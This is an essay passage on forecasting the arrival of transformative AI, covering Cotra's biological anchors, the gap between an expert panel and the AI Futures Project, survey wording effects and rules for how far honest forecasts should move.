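In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a more careful version of Kurzweil's comparison between computers and brains. Kurzweil had asked what it would cost to run a computer as powerful as a brain. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train an AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when someone could afford it. Longterm Wiki's *Biological Anchors* ranks Cotra's work among the most cited formal attempts at such a forecast.

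Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, so Cotra looked for biological processes that had produced intelligence and might bound the amount. Her lower bound is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Davidson, who borrowed the same anchors, takes a brain to perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, an estimate by his colleague Joseph Carlsmith. Thirty years are about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra's upper bound is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, which she estimated at about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to estimates between the two, based on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

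The rest of the calculation concerns supply. The computation available to a project is its budget multiplied by the computation a dollar buys, and better algorithms reduce the amount the project needs. For each possible requirement, Cotra could work out when supply would meet it, then weight the dates by how plausible she found each requirement.

The lowest and highest anchors are 17 powers of ten apart, or about 56 doublings. If the largest training runs double in size every year, they would take about 56 years to grow from the lowest anchor to the highest. If they double every six months, they would take about 28. The method therefore produces a wide range of dates and does little to narrow it.

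Neither end of the range is a firm bound. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3 × 10²³ operations to train, about a third of the estimate for a childhood. By 2022, developers had used more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model without producing AGI. This isn't very surprising, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. The evolutionary figure may be far too high, since evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence. But it counts only what happened inside nervous systems, and repeating the process on a computer would also take computation to simulate the environment.

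In 2021 Yudkowsky argued against the whole approach, on the grounds that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would predict when AI will arrive from the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. His objection is strong against any single anchor but weaker against a range of 17 powers of ten, which already allows for a great deal of ignorance. A new method could still bring the computing requirement below that range.

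In 2020, Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. Two years later she moved the median to 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. By November 2026 she was working at METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence, read naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year.

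### Two forecasts, two decades apart

The simplest way to get a range of dates is to ask people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date was 2047.

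The median date of 2050 applies only if AGI comes this century, and the median probability of that is 80%. If we treat these medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only in about 2057.

Half a year later the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published far earlier dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for AGI, which looked extreme when he chose it, now falls between the two groups' dates.

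| | Forecasting panel | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Date of forecast | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
| What AI must beat | A 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Top experts at virtually all tasks |
| Condition | AGI arrives before 2100 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecast | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) | 35–65% before 2028 |

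Differences in definition explain little of this gap, and in one respect make it harder to explain. The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier date for a harder achievement, since top experts are harder to beat than 90th-percentile professionals. The panel's question has other demanding terms. The AI must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces, and manage at least 90% of the useful tasks in each occupation. A majority of the panel must also agree that these conditions have been met. Such terms could add several years, since laboratories hold some models back and experts may take time to agree, but they could hardly add twenty.

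The polling dates also matter, because METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic came out on 5 November, between the two forecasts. The panel was already lagging behind progress in the spring. Its median expert predicted that the longest METR time horizon for 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

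The AI Futures Project's own forecasts give some idea of how much views shifted in half a year. In August its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In November he and all his co-authors thought it likely to arrive in 2027, a shift of a year or two. If the panel's forecast moved as far, its median would still be in the late 2040s.

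The last difference is that the panel's dates allow for governments or companies slowing AI development, while the AI Futures Project's dates assume they won't. If there were a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to matter, the 35–65% range would fall to 26–49%. That would bring the forecasts a little closer together, but most of the gap would remain. It reflects a real disagreement, chiefly about whether AI will soon speed up its own development enough to compress decades of progress into a few years.

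*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement among the experts. A median of 2050 therefore doesn't mean that a typical expert expects 2050.

The panel's early answers also suggest that it tends to predict dates that are too late. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. This happened in November 2026, fourteen years before the deadline, when the Riemann hypothesis was solved.

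### Small changes of wording

The gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project is smaller than the gap one survey produced by rephrasing a question. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. They asked others when it would be possible to fully automate every occupation, and the date for a 50% chance moved to 2116.

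The date for automating every occupation was 69 years later than the date for automating every task. It should have been no later, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons and priests, while "every task" sounds like a list to complete. Researchers' answers also implied later dates when Grace's team asked for the chance of success by a given year than when it asked for the year by which success would have a given chance.

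The year before, the same two questions had produced 2060 and 2164. The first date moved 13 years and the second 48 in one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. A difference between two surveys may therefore reflect their wording rather than a change in expert opinion, and a change in answers to one fixed question is much more trustworthy than the answers themselves.

The forecasting panel has had trouble with wording too. Some of its questions ask panellists to predict how the panel will later judge events, which helps when no measurement could settle the matter. But such questions are easy to misread, and according to a discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report because of an error over one of them. Someone who expects a quarter of the panel to describe progress as "rapid" in 2030 isn't necessarily giving rapid progress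 a 25% chance. She may be certain that progress will be slow and that a quarter of her colleagues will be wrong. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree, though its answer will still depend on who is on the panel.

### Early signs

Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 for decades, but forecasters can tie it to something they will see sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a story in which AI soon speeds up its own development, and 80% to one in which it doesn't. She says in advance that, by the end of the year, the pace of progress has a 60% chance of doubling in the first story and a 10% chance in the second. If it does double, the chance of the first story becomes

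(0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

If it doesn't, the chance falls to 10%. The calculation is easy, and it is useful because she writes down 60% and 10% beforehand. Otherwise she could decide afterwards that her story implied whatever happened.

In November, the AI Futures Project used a model to generate many possible futures and kept only those in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, the speedup it inferred from METR's report. In these futures, the median arrival date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

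Even the most aggressive version of the August model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Keeping only the futures that match therefore means relying on the few in which unusual assumptions happen to coincide. A model that assigned such a low probability to what happened may be wrong, in which case its forecasts for the following year are suspect too. Lifland and colleagues recognised this and looked for the mistake, but reached no firm conclusion. They gave most weight to the simpler methods' general agreement on around late 2027. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of those methods rely on the same information from Anthropic.

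The early sign is also uncertain, since METR gave a wide range for the speed-up and could only guess how much of it was due to AI. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic had the most important evidence removed from the published version, saying it could help competitors. Sceptics complained that too much was missing, and Cotra agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

Scenario writers use signs more loosely. They describe a possible future in detail so that readers can notice if the world starts to resemble it. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, began its AI scenarios by listing 25 factors that could shape the technology's course, much as the UN's climate panel and the oil company Shell do for theirs. It finished in April 2025 after eight months, during which it had to keep revising the scenarios because AI was changing.

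A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong as a whole. If it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, all ten have about an 11% chance of happening. Detail tends to make a scenario more convincing to readers even though it makes the scenario less likely. But writing one forces the forecaster to say what would happen between now and the predicted outcome. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who read it in 2025 without checking the date could have taken it for a garbled but basically reasonable history. This is impressive, but people noticed the account because it had done well, and nobody has collected the scenarios from 2021 that did not.

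### How far should an honest forecast move?

A forecaster ought to change her mind when she learns something, so published dates should move. They shouldn't move in a direction that she could have predicted. In the example above, the chance of 20% becomes 60% if the sign appears and 10% if it doesn't. The sign has a 20% chance of appearing, so the average is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%

which is where she started. If she expected to end up higher on average, she should have gone higher at once. This is the complaint that Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, makes about the reaction to METR's report. AI companies had been describing their own acceleration for months, and he thinks many people should have moved their dates earlier instead of waiting for METR to confirm it. His own estimate for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%.

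Some well-known forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic moved their dates later during 2025, and that in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. Revisions in both directions may show that forecasters are following the evidence, but they could also be overreacting to it.

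The size of the movements can help to tell these apart. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p and updates correctly, then the squares of all her later changes, up to the day the answer is known, add up on average to

p(1 − p)

If a forecaster starts at 20%, the squared changes in her forecast should add up to 0.16 on average (0.2 × 0.8) by the time the question is resolved. A single jump from 20% to 50% adds 0.3², or 0.09, which is more than half of that. If she goes from 20% to 50%, back to 20% and up to 50% again, her total is 0.27, and she has reason to suspect that she is reacting to noise.

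A similar rule applies to dates. On average, the squared change in a forecaster's expected date can't exceed the variance of her initial range. If that range is roughly bell-shaped and is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the answer, new evidence should move her central date outside it less than one time in five. One such move may be bad luck, but a forecaster whose date keeps leaving its old range gave ranges that were too narrow.

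Cotra's range met this standard. Her median moved ten years in two years, which is a large shift, but in 2020 she had given a 15% chance to dates before 2036, so the new median of 2040 was well within what she thought possible. The panel's range is wide too. If its experts adopted the AI Futures Project's view now, their median would move more than twenty years earlier, to well before their 25th percentile of 2039. That would be a large surprise, but it should count as a single surprise because they would all be responding to the same evidence. Most other forecasters are hard to test this way because they publish different kinds of range. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* relies on guesses for many of these ranges to make them comparable.

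The AI Futures Project fares worse, although it is unusually open about its changes. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely moved and that better models and evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Within three months, something happened that, by their own estimate, the model gave less than a 4% chance. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, the surprise was much smaller. But if their reading of METR is right, the August ranges were probably too narrow, and the November ranges may be too, since they come from largely the same people and partly the same model.

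A wide range allows for ordinary surprises, such as a slow year or an unexpected breakthrough, and discourages planning for a single date. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs superintelligence to come after 2027, and equally bad if it fails when superintelligence comes later than that. But the width usually comes from a model and doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong. Von Foerster's margin of five and a half years either way measured how well a curve fitted past population figures, and rested on the assumption that population would keep following it.
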